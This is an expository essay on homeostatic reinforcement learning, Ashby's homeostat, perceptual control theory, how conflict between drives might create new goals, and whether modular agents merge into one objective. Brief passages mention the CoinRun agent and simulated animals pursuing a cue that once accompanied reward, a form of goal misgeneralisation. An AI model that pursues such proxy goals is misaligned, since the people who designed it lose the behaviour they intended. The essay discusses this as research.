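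*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) describes a more demanding test, in which a simulated four-legged animal had to learn to walk as well as eat. A neural network controlled its eight joints. The animal lived in a walled arena with ten red and ten blue food balls, each of which restored one of two nutrients. It sensed its posture, the distance to nearby balls and its two nutrient levels, which fell a little at every step. If either level went too far above or below its set point, the animal died and the run ended. Otherwise a run lasted 60,000 steps, or 50 minutes of simulated time. An animal that ate nothing would have died after about five and a half minutes.

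Drive was the sum of squared deviations, and the main reward was the fall in drive. The researchers gave no separate reward for walking or reaching a ball. To help training, they subtracted a small penalty for poor posture and effort, so the reward was not purely homeostatic. The animals learned to move around and forage, and those with two independent nutrients tended to choose the colour of ball that supplied the nutrient they lacked.

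Yoshida and colleagues then froze the network and made balance impossible. Every ball now contained the same fixed mixture of both nutrients, so an animal could not get enough of one without getting too much or too little of the other. They ran 20 sessions with each mixture. Biologists have seen locusts settle such conflicts in three ways, and the simulated animals reproduced all three, depending on how their bodies processed food:

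| How the body processes the nutrients | How the animal compromises |
|---|---|
| Each nutrient is separate | It gets as close as possible to the ideal intake of both |
| A surplus of one makes up for a shortage of the other | Its surplus of one equals its shortage of the other |
| Only one nutrient affects the drive | It eats the right amount of that nutrient and ignores the other |

The reward function was the same in all three cases. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the nutrients separate and increased the weight on the blue one in stages, from 1:1 to 16:1. The animals gradually moved from the first kind of compromise towards the third. So the designer's weights determined how the animals settled a conflict, even though nobody programmed the individual choices.

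Some animals did not balance their nutrients as well as the theory predicted. When they lacked the blue nutrient, those with separate nutrients kept collecting blue balls, even in some tests where these contained mostly the red nutrient, so they took in far too much red. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that this habit came from training, when a ball's colour had reliably indicated its nutrient. Like the CoinRun agent, the animals had learned to pursue something that used to accompany the reward. The results show only how animals that survived the test compromised between the nutrients.

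Making the reward depend on the agent's state seems to matter. According to *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), Yoshida and colleagues found in earlier work that a simple reward for capturing food did not lead to homeostatic behaviour. Such an agent is rewarded for eating even when it is full.

These animals worked out for themselves how to walk and when to change foods, but they did not choose their goals. The researchers fixed the set points and weights, and no conflict between nutrients could change either. The homeostat, a machine built by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, went further in this respect because it could change its own wiring.

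### Two agents from 2026

A designer can have an agent balance values as well as bodily needs. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ValuePlanner, an agent that lives in a simulated home and decides what to do without instructions. Its seven values are adapted from a psychological theory of human values: physical security, a secure environment, pleasure, stimulation, achievement, stewardship and enrichment. A language model proposes a list of subgoals, and a critic checks whether another list would serve the values better. A conventional planning program then finds the actions needed for each subgoal or reports that the subgoal cannot be reached.

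ValuePlanner records the gain in each value separately, multiplies each gain by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A designer can turn a tidy agent into a pleasure-loving one by changing the weights. The scoring gives less credit for repeating similar actions so that the agent doesn't keep cleaning a clean table. This serves the same purpose as the shrinking reward for food when an animal is nearly full.

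Zhang and colleagues report that ValuePlanner produced coherent, self-directed behaviour that agents driven by instructions or needs did not. One of their measures, the total gain in value, favours ValuePlanner because ValuePlanner is built to maximise it. The animals that warmed up before the ethanol arrived are a counterexample to Zhang and colleagues' view that homeostatic signals are mainly reactive. Their stronger objection is that bodily needs give an agent no way to weigh long-term aims such as achievement. Keramati and Gutkin likewise say that their theory covers only rewards tied to a regulated quantity, and they leave social rewards and novelty to future work.

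*Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) adds needs to an agent that already has a task. Simulated robots search for a hidden target, and a penalty grows as their battery level and mission time move out of the preferred range. A low battery therefore strengthens the incentive to take an efficient route. The system learned faster and operated more safely than standard reinforcement learners, but it also included other mechanisms inspired by animal learning, so the improvement can't be credited to the needs alone.

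### Does the brain use one currency?

An animal that is hungry and thirsty has to compare food with water, and the simplest way would be to measure both on a common scale. Vamplew and colleagues accept that the brain may have such a scale in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that responds more strongly to the value of food when an animal is hungry. But they argue that how the animal's needs convert to this scale changes with context, which limits any account based on a single objective.

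The hungry and thirsty animal in the first table also has a changing exchange rate between food and water. A unit of food is worth 5/7 of a unit of water at the start and 5/3 after two drinks, but the same formula produces both rates. A changing exchange rate therefore rules out a reward that gives food and water fixed values, but not a scalar reward that depends on the state of the body. To rule that out too, researchers would have to find animals whose choices no stable formula could describe, even after accounting for all their relevant needs.

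Vamplew and colleagues argue that dopamine is better understood as a prediction error than as a single reward signal, although many kinds of reward release it. A prediction error is the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. If the animal expects 7 from drinking and gets 7, the error is zero and no dopamine is released. They also cite a model by Byrnes with three kinds of dopamine signal, for basic goals, carrying out movements and other forms of learning. Even if there were only one signal, they argue, evolution would have hard-coded it to serve many objectives.

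Recent studies, several of them reviewed in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), link dopamine to a growing list of needs. Grove and colleagues (2022) traced a pathway that carries information about fluid balance from the hypothalamus, which monitors the body, to a region that contains dopamine neurons. Their mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better, so a drink's effects after swallowing can guide learning, as well as its taste. In a preprint, Ozawa and colleagues (2025) report that the value signals in one dopamine system depend on the body's balance of water and sodium. Liu and colleagues (2025) found a circuit in the hypothalamus that regulates the need for company, and Yoshida and colleagues suggest that such social needs may reach the dopamine system in much the same way as hunger.

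These findings fit Keramati and Gutkin's theory, in which every need affects the reward, but they don't show whether dopamine carries one signal or several. The needs might combine into one total before they reach the dopamine neurons, or different groups of neurons might each calculate an error for a different need. Grove and colleagues write of dopamine "subsystems", which suggests that different groups at least partly handle different needs. Researchers could test this by recording from the same neurons while varying hunger and thirst independently. If the neurons carried a single total, each one should respond equally to an unexpected drink and an unexpected meal that reduced the drive by the same amount.

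## How conflict between goals could create new goals

A meal does not change an animal's set points, however the brain compares food with water. The next day, hunger and thirst compete again over the same two quantities. The conflict account therefore needs a mechanism by which such competition changes the system and gives it new goals.

### A machine that rewires itself

A kitten's behaviour in front of a fire is chaotic at first and later becomes effective. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) asked how the right changes happen inside the kitten when nobody steps in to make them. He concluded that each change can be aimless, as long as the changes continue while things go badly and stop when they go well.

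Ashby built the homeostat to test this idea. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The angle of each magnet stood for one of an organism's essential variables, the quantities it must keep within limits to survive. The angle also determined the current that the unit sent to the other three, and those currents pushed the other magnets. With some wirings, the magnets returned to the centre whenever someone displaced them, but with others they drove one another further and further from it.

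When a magnet swung about 45° from the centre, a rotary switch in its unit moved to the next of 25 positions. Each position set the strength and direction of the incoming currents to values that Ashby took from a table of random numbers. The switch moved again every two or three seconds until the magnet came back. Four switches gave 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.

In one test, the operator reversed a connection so that a unit pushed its own magnet the wrong way. The magnet ran past its limit, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to work. After a second reversal, three settings failed before the fourth brought the magnet back. In another test, the operator tied two magnets together with a light glass fibre, which nobody had considered when the machine was built. The homeostat became unstable, then found a setting that worked with the fibre in place. When the operator removed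 the fibre, the machine became unstable again, so the new setting had come to depend on it.

An ordinary autopilot with its controls connected in reverse would make every roll worse until the plane crashed. Ashby argued that a homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse, but only until the roll passed a set limit. It would then switch to other connections until one of them levelled the plane.

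Ashby believed that animals learn this way too, and cited the biologist Herbert Jennings's observations of *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal. When Jennings released a cloud of coloured grains over it, the animal bent aside, then reversed the current of water around its mouth, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. The changes stopped once the animal escaped the grains. But *Stentor* usually tried its responses in the same order and left the most disruptive until last, so its search was less random than the homeostat's.

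The homeostat did reorganise, because it changed its own wiring as well as its actions, but it did not acquire a new goal. Its builder set the 45° limits, and rewiring could not change them or give the machine a fifth quantity to regulate.

### Two control loops in one room

Perceptual control theory puts reorganisation inside a hierarchy of goals. Its central claim is that living things act to control what they perceive (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011, *Perceptual Control Theory*). A control loop compares a perceived quantity with a set point and responds to the difference, or error. The loop's gain is how strongly it responds.

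Suppose it is 0°C outside and an air-conditioning unit can heat or cool a room. Its output is the number of degrees by which it changes the room's temperature, x. With a gain of 50,

x = 50 × (set point − x)

If the set point is 20, x is 50/51 × 20, or about 19.6. If the weather warms by 10 degrees, the room warms by only about 0.2.

Now suppose the owner keeps wine in the same room and installs a second unit, also with a gain of 50, to hold the temperature at 10. The temperature is now the sum of the two outputs:

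x = 50 × (10 − x) + 50 × (20 − x) = 1,500 − 100x

This gives x = 1,500/101, or about 14.9.

| | Unit with set point 10 | Unit with set point 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature when it works alone | 9.8 | 19.6 |
| Output when it works alone | 9.8 | 19.6 |
| Temperature when both work | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Output when both work | −243 | +257 |

Each unit's output is far larger than it would be alone, yet both miss their set points by about 5 degrees. More powerful units, with a gain of 500, would still leave the temperature at about 15, but their outputs would grow to about −2,493 and +2,507. Someone measuring the temperature might not notice any conflict, because the room behaves as if it had a single unit with a set point of 15. Powers and colleagues call this apparent set point a virtual reference signal.

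No real unit could cool a room by 243 degrees. Suppose each unit can change the temperature by at most 30 degrees, and it is 15°C outside. With one heating and the other cooling at full power, the room stays at 15°C, as it would with both switched off. If it warms to 18°C outside, the room warms to 18°C too. Lasting conflict can therefore destroy control as well as waste effort.

### Where new set points come from

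In perceptual control theory, most loops get their set points from higher loops. Only the lowest loops move muscles, and the rest act by adjusting the set points of the loops below them. For example, a person might press a button to ring a doorbell, and ring the doorbell so that Aunt Mary will open the door. Powers and colleagues tentatively propose eleven levels in humans, from the intensity of a sensation up to concepts such as the self.

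This hierarchy makes conflict between goals likely. For example, someone who wants to be a good person may try to be both firm and accommodating. Each aim serves the same higher goal, but in many situations the person cannot be both.

Powers and his co-authors adopted Ashby's idea to explain how the hierarchy changes. When an inborn quantity such as body temperature stays away from its set point, the organisation of the nervous system changes at random until a new arrangement reduces the error. Powers and his co-authors call this reorganisation the polar opposite of reinforcement, because it starts when a benefit is lacking and stops when the benefit arrives, whereas in reinforcement a benefit strengthens the behaviour that produced it.

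They support the contrast with an experiment on rats that had to press a lever for all their food. The rats ate 20 to 25 grams a day whether a gram took 20 presses or 1,000. A theory in which food simply strengthens pressing would predict less pressing when each press produced less food. This is good evidence that rats defend a set point, but it doesn't rule out an explanation based on reward. If the reward is a fall in hunger, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, a rat that has eaten too little gets more reward from each gram, so it has a reason to keep pressing.

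Reorganisation resolves a conflict permanently only if it reaches the level that sets the incompatible goals. In the room, better fans would not help. Changing both set points to 15 would end the conflict, since each unit would then add about 7.4 degrees and the temperature would stay at 14.9. But the wine would still be too warm and the people too cold. Moving the wine to a cellar would serve both purposes, and would replace the goal of keeping this room at 10 with the goal of keeping the cellar at 10. The new goal is still a means of protecting the wine. Perceptual control theory has the same limit at the top of the process, because genes determine the set points of the inborn quantities that start and stop reorganisation.

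The evidence for perceptual control theory is strongest for simple movements. When a person followed a moving target with a mouse for one minute, a control-loop model differed from the person's movements by only 3.6% of the target's range. This is little evidence of how people revise their idea of being good. Alignment Forum's *Perceptual Control Theory*, a wiki entry last updated in 2020, notes that the theory rules out few possible minds. It also links to critics who suspect that some of the theory's successes came from adjusting the models' parameters to fit the data.

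### The infant and the smile

Muraven's 2017 proposal described how people choose between goals, but not how simple goals grow into complex ones. He takes up that question in *Creating Complex Goals*, a forum post that draws on his 2025 preprint about the Goal Dynamics (GOLDY) model.

The post starts with an infant who needs both to be close to a caregiver and to explore. Neither need goes away permanently. The need to explore grows while the caregiver holds the infant, and the need for closeness grows once the infant is on the floor. Muraven compares the result to a livelock, a computing term for a state in which a system stays busy but makes no progress.

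Suppose each of the infant's two needs grows by 1 point a minute when neglected and falls by 1 point a minute when met. If both start at 5, the total stays at 10 however the infant divides its time. Then the infant discovers that it can play on the floor and look up at the caregiver's smile. The caregiver has often smiled while holding the infant, so the smile now provides some of the same comfort.

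| What the infant does | Need for closeness, per minute | Need to explore, per minute | Total, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the caregiver's arms | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Plays on the floor | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Plays on the floor and watches for a smile | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

After five minutes of play with smiles, the need to explore has fallen to 0 and the need for closeness to 2.5. Muraven claims that seeking smiles then becomes a goal in its own right. The same process later produces more abstract and longer-term goals, such as spoken approval, good grades and acceptance by society. An agent may find these goals by searching at random, copying others or being taught, and it tends to drop any that make things worse.

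The infant example illustrates Muraven's claim but does not test it. He cites research on infants' attachment and exploration, but the post offers no experiment testing whether conflict causes the new goal, which is the most important step in the argument. His University at Albany staff page, *Mark Muraven*, says only that the way people resolve conflicts "might help to explain" how complex goals emerge.

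### Conflict reduction as another reward

A defender of the reward account can describe the infant without mentioning conflict, by defining its drive as the sum of its squared needs and its reward as the fall in drive. With both needs at 5, the drive is 25 + 25 = 50. A minute in the caregiver's arms raises it to 16 + 36 = 52, a reward of −2. A minute of play with a smile lowers it to 20.25 + 16 = 36.25, a reward of 13.75. An ordinary reinforcement learner would therefore learn to watch for smiles. *Creating Complex Goals* nearly accepts this description, since it says that even a mature agent would keep using reinforcement learning to test whether new behaviours reduce conflict and still meet the underlying needs.

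Both parts of that test are necessary. If the only aim were to reduce conflict, the owner of the room could switch off the unit that cools the wine, which would end the conflict but spoil the wine. But once the test also includes the needs, it closely resembles reducing total unmet need, which is a single number.

The best reply is that conflict could determine which new goals last, much as fitness determines which traits last in evolution, while the agent itself cares about smiles or grades. On this view the agent can still have new goals, but much of the contrast between the two accounts disappears, because training on a single reward can also give a system many motives.

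Ashby's machine, the homeostat, doesn't maximise anything. He defines trial and error as a process in which each trial merely differs from the last, and which stops at the first trial that brings relief. The homeostat keeps a wiring that barely holds its magnets within their limits for as long as it would keep a perfect one. A designer could still express this as a reward of −1 outside the limits and 0 inside them. But the homeostat stops searching once all its magnets are within their limits, while the pebble collector always has a reason to look for a better plan.

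The drawback of that difference is that the homeostat, as Ashby acknowledges, cannot improve gradually, as a puppy does when it becomes steadier on its legs. In the version that Powers and colleagues describe, reorganisation slows as the error shrinks. This lets the system respond to partial success, but it also requires a measure of how large the error is, which reintroduces something very like a scalar reward.

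### When a new goal belongs to the system

Someone who could see only the homeostat's magnets might call a change in its behaviour spontaneous, while someone who could also see the switches would know the cause. Ashby held that both observers are right about the variables they can see. An agent's behaviour can therefore look self-directed simply because its workings are hidden. But knowing the cause does not rule out self-direction, because the cause may lie inside the system, as it did when the homeostat moved its own switches.

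A goal is not the system's own just because it has an internal cause. The CoinRun agent's goal of running to the right had an internal cause, but the agent did not choose it. Muraven's phrase "in their own right" suggests a stricter test. Researchers could give the infant all the closeness it needed, or arrange for smiles to stop bringing comfort. If the infant then lost interest in smiles, it had wanted them only as a means to something else.

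If the infant kept looking for smiles, it might still be acting out of habit, as the simulated animals that kept collecting blue balls probably were. A better sign of a new goal would be that the infant found unfamiliar ways to get a smile, such as crawling round a chair that blocked its view, because it would then be adjusting its actions to reach a result that no longer served the original need.

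Muraven's earlier work makes this harder to establish. His March 2017 paper says that the most basic goals are probably unchangeable, and that the same desire for competence makes a baby explore and later makes an adult take up a hobby. *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* adds that such top-level goals ultimately drive all behaviour. Muraven relies on this continuity when he argues that agents modelled on human self-regulation would be safer. But the more a hobby depends on the need for competence, the more it looks like a flexible means of meeting that need rather than a new goal.

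Muraven could reply that this standard would also deny adults their own goals. Nobody chooses to be born with a need for closeness, and most adult ambitions can probably be traced to some early need. On this view, a later goal is a person's own if it can prevail over the need that produced it. For example, a woman who learned to argue well because it pleased her parents might now defend an opinion even though she loses their approval by doing so. Her interest in the truth grew out of a wish for approval but no longer depends on it. An artificial agent would have a reasonable claim to choice of ends if it could do the same, but not if it returned to its original needs in every such case.

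### Taking turns, giving up or finding a compromise

Most competing needs do not require a new goal, because taking turns works well enough. The infant is stuck only because its needs grow as fast as it can meet them. If the need it attended to fell by 3 points a minute while the other rose by 1, the total would fall by 2 points a minute and taking turns would work. At those rates, an agent that met one need at a time could reduce the total with three needs and hold it steady with four, but the total would rise with five.

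This suggests that new goals should appear when an agent has too many needs, or needs that grow too quickly, for it to meet them in turn. Muraven similarly suggests that the timing of a child's development may depend on when conflict is greatest.

People also respond to competing goals in other ways. *Dynamics of multiple-goal pursuit* (2007) used a diary study and two experiments to test a model that predicts when people will try harder, ease off, abandon a goal or switch to another. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, found that people prefer a goal on which they have already made progress. Their model attributes this to a kind of momentum that keeps people committed even when circumstances change. This momentum lowered performance in their experiment, but they argue that it can help with long-term goals in real life. It would also prevent dithering without creating a new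 goal.

An agent could also respond to the conflict by ignoring one of its needs. In Muraven's model this cannot last, because the longer the agent holds back a competing goal, the weaker its ability to do so becomes. This explains why the agent eventually switches goals, but not why it would create a new one, since it could alternate between the existing goals forever.

Conflict between goals may also do harm without creating new goals. *Goal Conflict Linked to Psychological Distress*, from Neuroscience News, describes a survey of more than 200 young adults in which people with more conflict between their goals reported more symptoms of anxiety and depression. Conflict did not predict that the symptoms would worsen over the following month, and the survey cannot show whether the conflict caused the symptoms or the symptoms caused the conflict.

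The best answer to all these alternatives comes from another of Ashby's tests. The operator reversed one of the homeostat's connections from time to time, so the machine faced two environments in turn. A wiring that suited only one of them lasted until the next reversal, and the machine kept the first wiring that suited both. It settled on a compromise even though nobody had designed it to look for one. Muraven could argue that switching between needs or suppressing one also leaves the conflict in place, so the agent keeps searching until it finds something that serves both.

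Such a search becomes too slow as the number of environments grows. Suppose one wiring in ten suits any given environment, and finding one takes a second on average. A wiring that suits three environments is then one in a thousand and takes 100 seconds to find. Ashby calculated that finding one for twenty environments would take 3.2 billion centuries, and he concluded that brains cannot work this way. A goal that served twenty needs at once would be just as hard to find by chance. In a 2017 paper, Muraven also warns that goals which serve several purposes may be rare and less efficient. For example, studying in a group provides company but may teach a student less than studying alone.

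Muraven includes copying and teaching, which would make the search much shorter. But a child who values good grades because her parents taught her to has received that goal from someone else. Copying and teaching therefore make the process fast enough to be plausible, but they also weaken the claim that nobody gave the agent its new goals. Muraven could answer that teaching only supplies possible goals and that the child keeps the ones that fit her own needs, so two children with the same parents might end up with different goals.

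A compromise doesn't have to be abstract either, since a smile is as concrete as a hug. The most plausible reason for abstraction is that general goals work in more situations. A smile helps only while the caregiver is in sight, whereas a child who values approval can get it from a teacher, a friend or a letter. This explains why an abstract goal would last once an agent had it, but not how an agent that knew only about smiles would form the idea of approval. *How people find better lifegoals* (Sheldon, Lee and Reeve, 2024) offers a different starting point by comparing finding a new life goal to creative work, with stages such as preparation and incubation.

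### What people have built and measured

The homeostat clearly demonstrated reorganisation, but it had only four units and could change only its wiring. It also had no memory of past solutions, so if it adapted to one environment and then to another, it had to start again when the first returned. Ashby pointed out that a child who learns two times three does not forget two times two. An agent whose goals grew more complex over the years would need to keep what it had learned, so it could not simply be a larger homeostat.

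Moore (2016), in *PCT and Beyond*, applies perceptual control theory to machines that communicate with people and begins to develop a framework for an agent driven by needs. Muraven ended his March 2017 paper by calling for research on how to train independent goals and make them more complex. In a later post, he says the approach should work "in principle" but reports no agent that has used it. Lucas (2025), in *Towards a Coherent Understanding of Goal Conflict*, a doctoral thesis about the workplace, concludes that researchers have no shared understanding of goal conflict itself and have treated it as a black box.

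A direct test would need at least three groups of simulated infants. In the first, closeness and exploration would be separate goals, and meeting one would increase the need for the other. The second group would have the same goals but could meet both at once. Muraven's model predicts that the first group would be much more likely than the second to start seeking smiles. The third group would face the same conflict as the first but learn from a single reward, the fall in total drive. Researchers could then satisfy every infant's need for closeness, block its view of the caregiver, and record which infants still found a way to see a smile. If only the first group did so, conflict between separate goals would have produced something that a single reward had not. If the third group did so just as often, the single reward would be the simpler explanation.

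## Whether competing drives merge into one agent

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2023) compares simulated agents that have a separate learner for each bodily need with agents that have one learner for the total. The agents with separate learners met their needs better, but the study did not look for new goals. An agent also has only one body, so something has to turn the learners' separate judgements into a single action, and that step could merge the drives into one objective again.

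### One learner for each need

In this kind of modular agent, each learner receives reward only for its own need. For every available action it estimates a Q-value, the return it expects if the agent takes that action now. An arbitrator adds up the Q-values and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose a robot that needs food and water can take one of three paths:

| Path | Food learner's Q-value | Water learner's Q-value | Total |
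|---|---|---|---|
| To the orchard | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| To the lake | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| To a stream with a few berries | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The robot goes to the stream, which neither learner ranks first. If each learner had reported only its top-ranked path, neither would have proposed the stream. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) likewise prefer having the parts report Q-values to having them recommend actions.

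*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by the same group, describes one version of the comparison in detail. The agent was placed in the middle of a grid with a different resource concentrated near each of the four corners, and it could see only the nine squares around it. It had four internal levels, which started at 0.5 and had a set point of 5. Each level fell by 0.004 per step, so a level at its set point would run out in 1,250 steps unless the agent topped it up. The agent had a single life of 30,000 steps and had to learn while its levels fell.

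The single learner used Keramati and Gutkin's reward, the fall in total drive. The modular agent had four learners, each rewarded for the fall in one drive. Both designs had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and received the same observations.

Reinforcement learners normally need a period of random behaviour to discover what their world contains. The single learner did better the longer this period lasted, up to 10,000 steps, the longest that Dulberg and colleagues tried. With almost no random behaviour, the modular agent did at least as well as the best single learners. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need also produces exploration that is useful for the others. When the agent goes to a distant corner for water, for example, its food learner also learns what is there.

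Halfway through the run, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, while the single learner's levels drifted and did not clearly recover.

Some of that difference may come from the reward formula and have little to do with modularity. The researchers used Keramati and Gutkin's drive formula with n = 4 and m = 2, so a deviation in one need reduces the single learner's reward for meeting another. For a learner with only one need, the formula reduces to the square of its deviation. A level fixed at 20 is 15 units from its set point. If the single learner then reduces another deficit from 3 to 2, it earns

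√(15⁴ + 3⁴) − √(15⁴ + 2⁴) ≈ 225.18 − 225.04 = 0.14

The module responsible for that need earns 9 − 4 = 5. Before the change, a single learner with no other deficits would also have earned 5. So if the researchers applied the formula as they wrote it, the stuck level cut the single learner's reward for looking after its other needs to about a thirty-fifth of what it had been. A single learner rewarded for the fall in the sum of squared deficits would be a fairer comparison, because its reward would equal the sum of the modules' rewards.

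The 2023 experiments used a wider variety of environments. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* reports that modular agents again explored without being made to, adapted to changing environments, and coped better as the number of needs grew. The paper attributes their advantage to both exploration and efficient representation, which means that each learner can focus on what matters to its own need.

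Dividing a task among several learners can greatly reduce the number of states each one has to handle. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) uses the game Pac-Boy as a test, in which the title character collects fruit in a small maze while avoiding two ghosts. The maze has 76 positions, and any of 75 may hold a fruit, so the game has about 10²⁸ possible states. A learner responsible for one uneaten fruit needs only Pac-Boy's position, so it has just 76 states to handle.

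### Does adding the scores restore a single objective?

If every learner predicts its own return correctly, the sum of their Q-values is the return an agent would expect from the sum of the rewards. The modular agent then chooses the same actions as a single learner with that summed reward. Russell and Zimdars proved that when each learner uses Sarsa, a method that learns the value of what the whole agent actually does, the agent ends up with the best policy for the summed reward.

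The equivalence fails if each learner assumes that it will be in charge from the next step onwards. This is what happens when each uses Q-learning separately. Laroche and colleagues give an example that works as follows. A robot stands at a junction with food on the left and water on the right. Each is worth 1 point, and the run ends when the robot reaches either. With a discount factor of 0.9, the learners' scores are:

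| Action | Food learner | Water learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Each learner values waiting at 0.9 because it assumes the robot will take that learner's preferred action at the next step. The robot therefore waits, gets the same scores again, and never eats or drinks. The result resembles the old philosophical puzzle of the donkey that starves between food and water because it has no reason to prefer either. A coin toss would save the donkey by breaking the tie, but it wouldn't help the robot, because waiting scores higher than both eating and drinking.

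With two equal goals, this trap appears whenever the discount factor is above 0.5. Dulberg and colleagues used Q-learning in each module and set the discount factor to 0.5 because that value worked best for the single learner. Their results therefore don't show how the same modules would behave if they had to plan far ahead.

Laroche and colleagues fix this fault by making each learner predict what the arbitrator will do next. They show that the whole agent then reaches the best policy for the combined reward, if every learner observes the full state of the world. A modular agent without the fault therefore chooses as an agent with one objective would, though having separate learners can still help it explore better and learn faster.

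A more general result supports the same conclusion. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi showed that if a group and each of its members satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) applies the theorem to the competing interests of a single agent. On these assumptions the weights can't change between situations, so drives that combine rationally already amount to one utility function.

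Pitis then shows that the merger has a price when drives differ in patience. He imagines an agent that can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two values gives:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
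| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The agent's best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the next day it faces the same table, so it plays again. Because it makes this choice every day, it never starts work, which is the worst of its plans.

The agent can avoid this by remembering how much weight each drive has left. Viewed from the first day, play on the second day counts for half its value and work for nine-tenths. Playing on the second day and then working is therefore worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, while working from the second day on is worth 2.70, so the agent starts work. Pitis proves that a reward without such a memory cannot consistently combine drives with different discount factors, and that remembering one extra number per drive is enough.

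A defender of single rewards can accept this, since it is another case where the agent's state has to include something about the past. But the merged agent no longer treats its drives alike. After ten days, the weight on play has fallen to about 0.3% of the weight on work, although the agent enjoys a day's play as much as ever. Pitis also considers a way of combining the interests that is fairer to later ones but less consistent. An agent whose drives differ in patience therefore has to choose between keeping to its plans and continuing to give weight to all its drives.

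### Trades that leave a divided agent worse off

Drives need not combine by addition, and some researchers argue that those which combine in other ways will come under pressure to merge. The simplest version of the argument uses a circle of trades. Suppose an animal chooses where to go by a majority vote among three drives:

| Drive | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
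| Hunger | Orchard | Cave | Meadow |
| Tiredness | Cave | Meadow | Orchard |
| Loneliness | Meadow | Orchard | Cave |

Suppose an animal's hunger, tiredness and loneliness vote on where it goes. Hunger and loneliness prefer the orchard to the cave, tiredness and loneliness prefer the meadow to the orchard, and hunger and tiredness prefer the cave to the meadow. Starting in the cave, the animal goes to the orchard, then the meadow, then back to the cave. If each trip takes one unit of energy, it has used three units to return to where it started. An animal that gave each place a single score could not go round like this, because each move would have to take it to a higher-scoring place. The wasted energy is a reason to expect natural selection, training or a designer to replace the voting rule.

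If each drive can veto changes, a system avoids wasting resources by going in circles, without combining the drives into a single score. In the 2019 essay *Why Subagents?*, the AI researcher John Wentworth argued that many systems behave like a committee whose members must all agree to a change. Such a system has incomplete preferences, so it may refuse to exchange A for B and also refuse to exchange B for A. Wentworth's main example was a financial market, in which people trade only when both sides gain.

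Nate Soares, another AI researcher, changed his mind. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* is Soares's version of their conversation. Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, then set out the case that members of such a committee would do better by making a contract that completes their preferences. John and David have to share a pizza, and they value the toppings like this:

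| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

They start with cheese, and other people offer them exchanges at random. Each can veto an exchange, and neither considers later offers. Suppose the offers are mushroom then anchovy on half the evenings, and anchovy then pepperoni on the other half.

On the first kind of evening, both accept mushroom. David would like to swap it for anchovy, but John vetoes this because he would fall from 2 to 1, so they eat mushroom. On the second kind, both accept anchovy because both prefer it to cheese. John would like to swap it for pepperoni, but David vetoes this because he would fall from 3 to 2, so they eat anchovy. Over the two evenings, David averages 2 and John averages 1.5.

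Suppose that, before any offers arrive, John agrees to let the pair trade mushroom for anchovy, and David agrees to let them trade anchovy for pepperoni. They then eat anchovy on the first kind of evening and pepperoni on the second. David's average rises to 2.5 and John's to 2, because they eat anchovy as often as before and pepperoni has replaced mushroom, which both like less. The pair now ranks pepperoni first, then anchovy, mushroom and cheese, as one person with consistent tastes might.

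The contract needs adjusting if the second kind of evening is three times as common. David averages 2.5 without a contract and only 2.25 with it, so he would refuse to sign. He could instead agree to a draw with a one-in-three chance of removing his veto. They would then eat anchovy on three-quarters of evenings, as before, and pepperoni on the remaining quarter. David would average 2.75, and John's average would rise from 1.25 to 1.5. If the draw left David's veto in place, the pair would treat anchovy and pepperoni as equals and rank both above mushroom, which is also a consistent order.

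Wentworth and Lorell call their argument intuitive and not fully rigorous, and they list several gaps. John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign a contract. The argument also requires them to agree about which offers are likely. If people offered to swap particular toppings, the pair might want mushroom so they could exchange it later, and its value would then change during the evening. The bargaining over who gives up what could also fail.

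Drives such as hunger and thirst cannot negotiate the contract themselves, so the argument also requires natural selection, training or a designer to create it, as Wentworth and Lorell suggest. But none of these would remove an inconsistency that did no harm in practice. Training would correct a vacuum cleaner that drove back and forth between the dining table and the dock, because it would collect less dust. It would not correct circular preferences among rooms the vacuum cleaner never visited.

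### Can the parts stay separate?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that consistency requires complete preferences. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), he argues that the theorems people usually cite show only that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it maximised expected utility. They do not show that an agent that violates the axioms must end up with something worse than it could have had.

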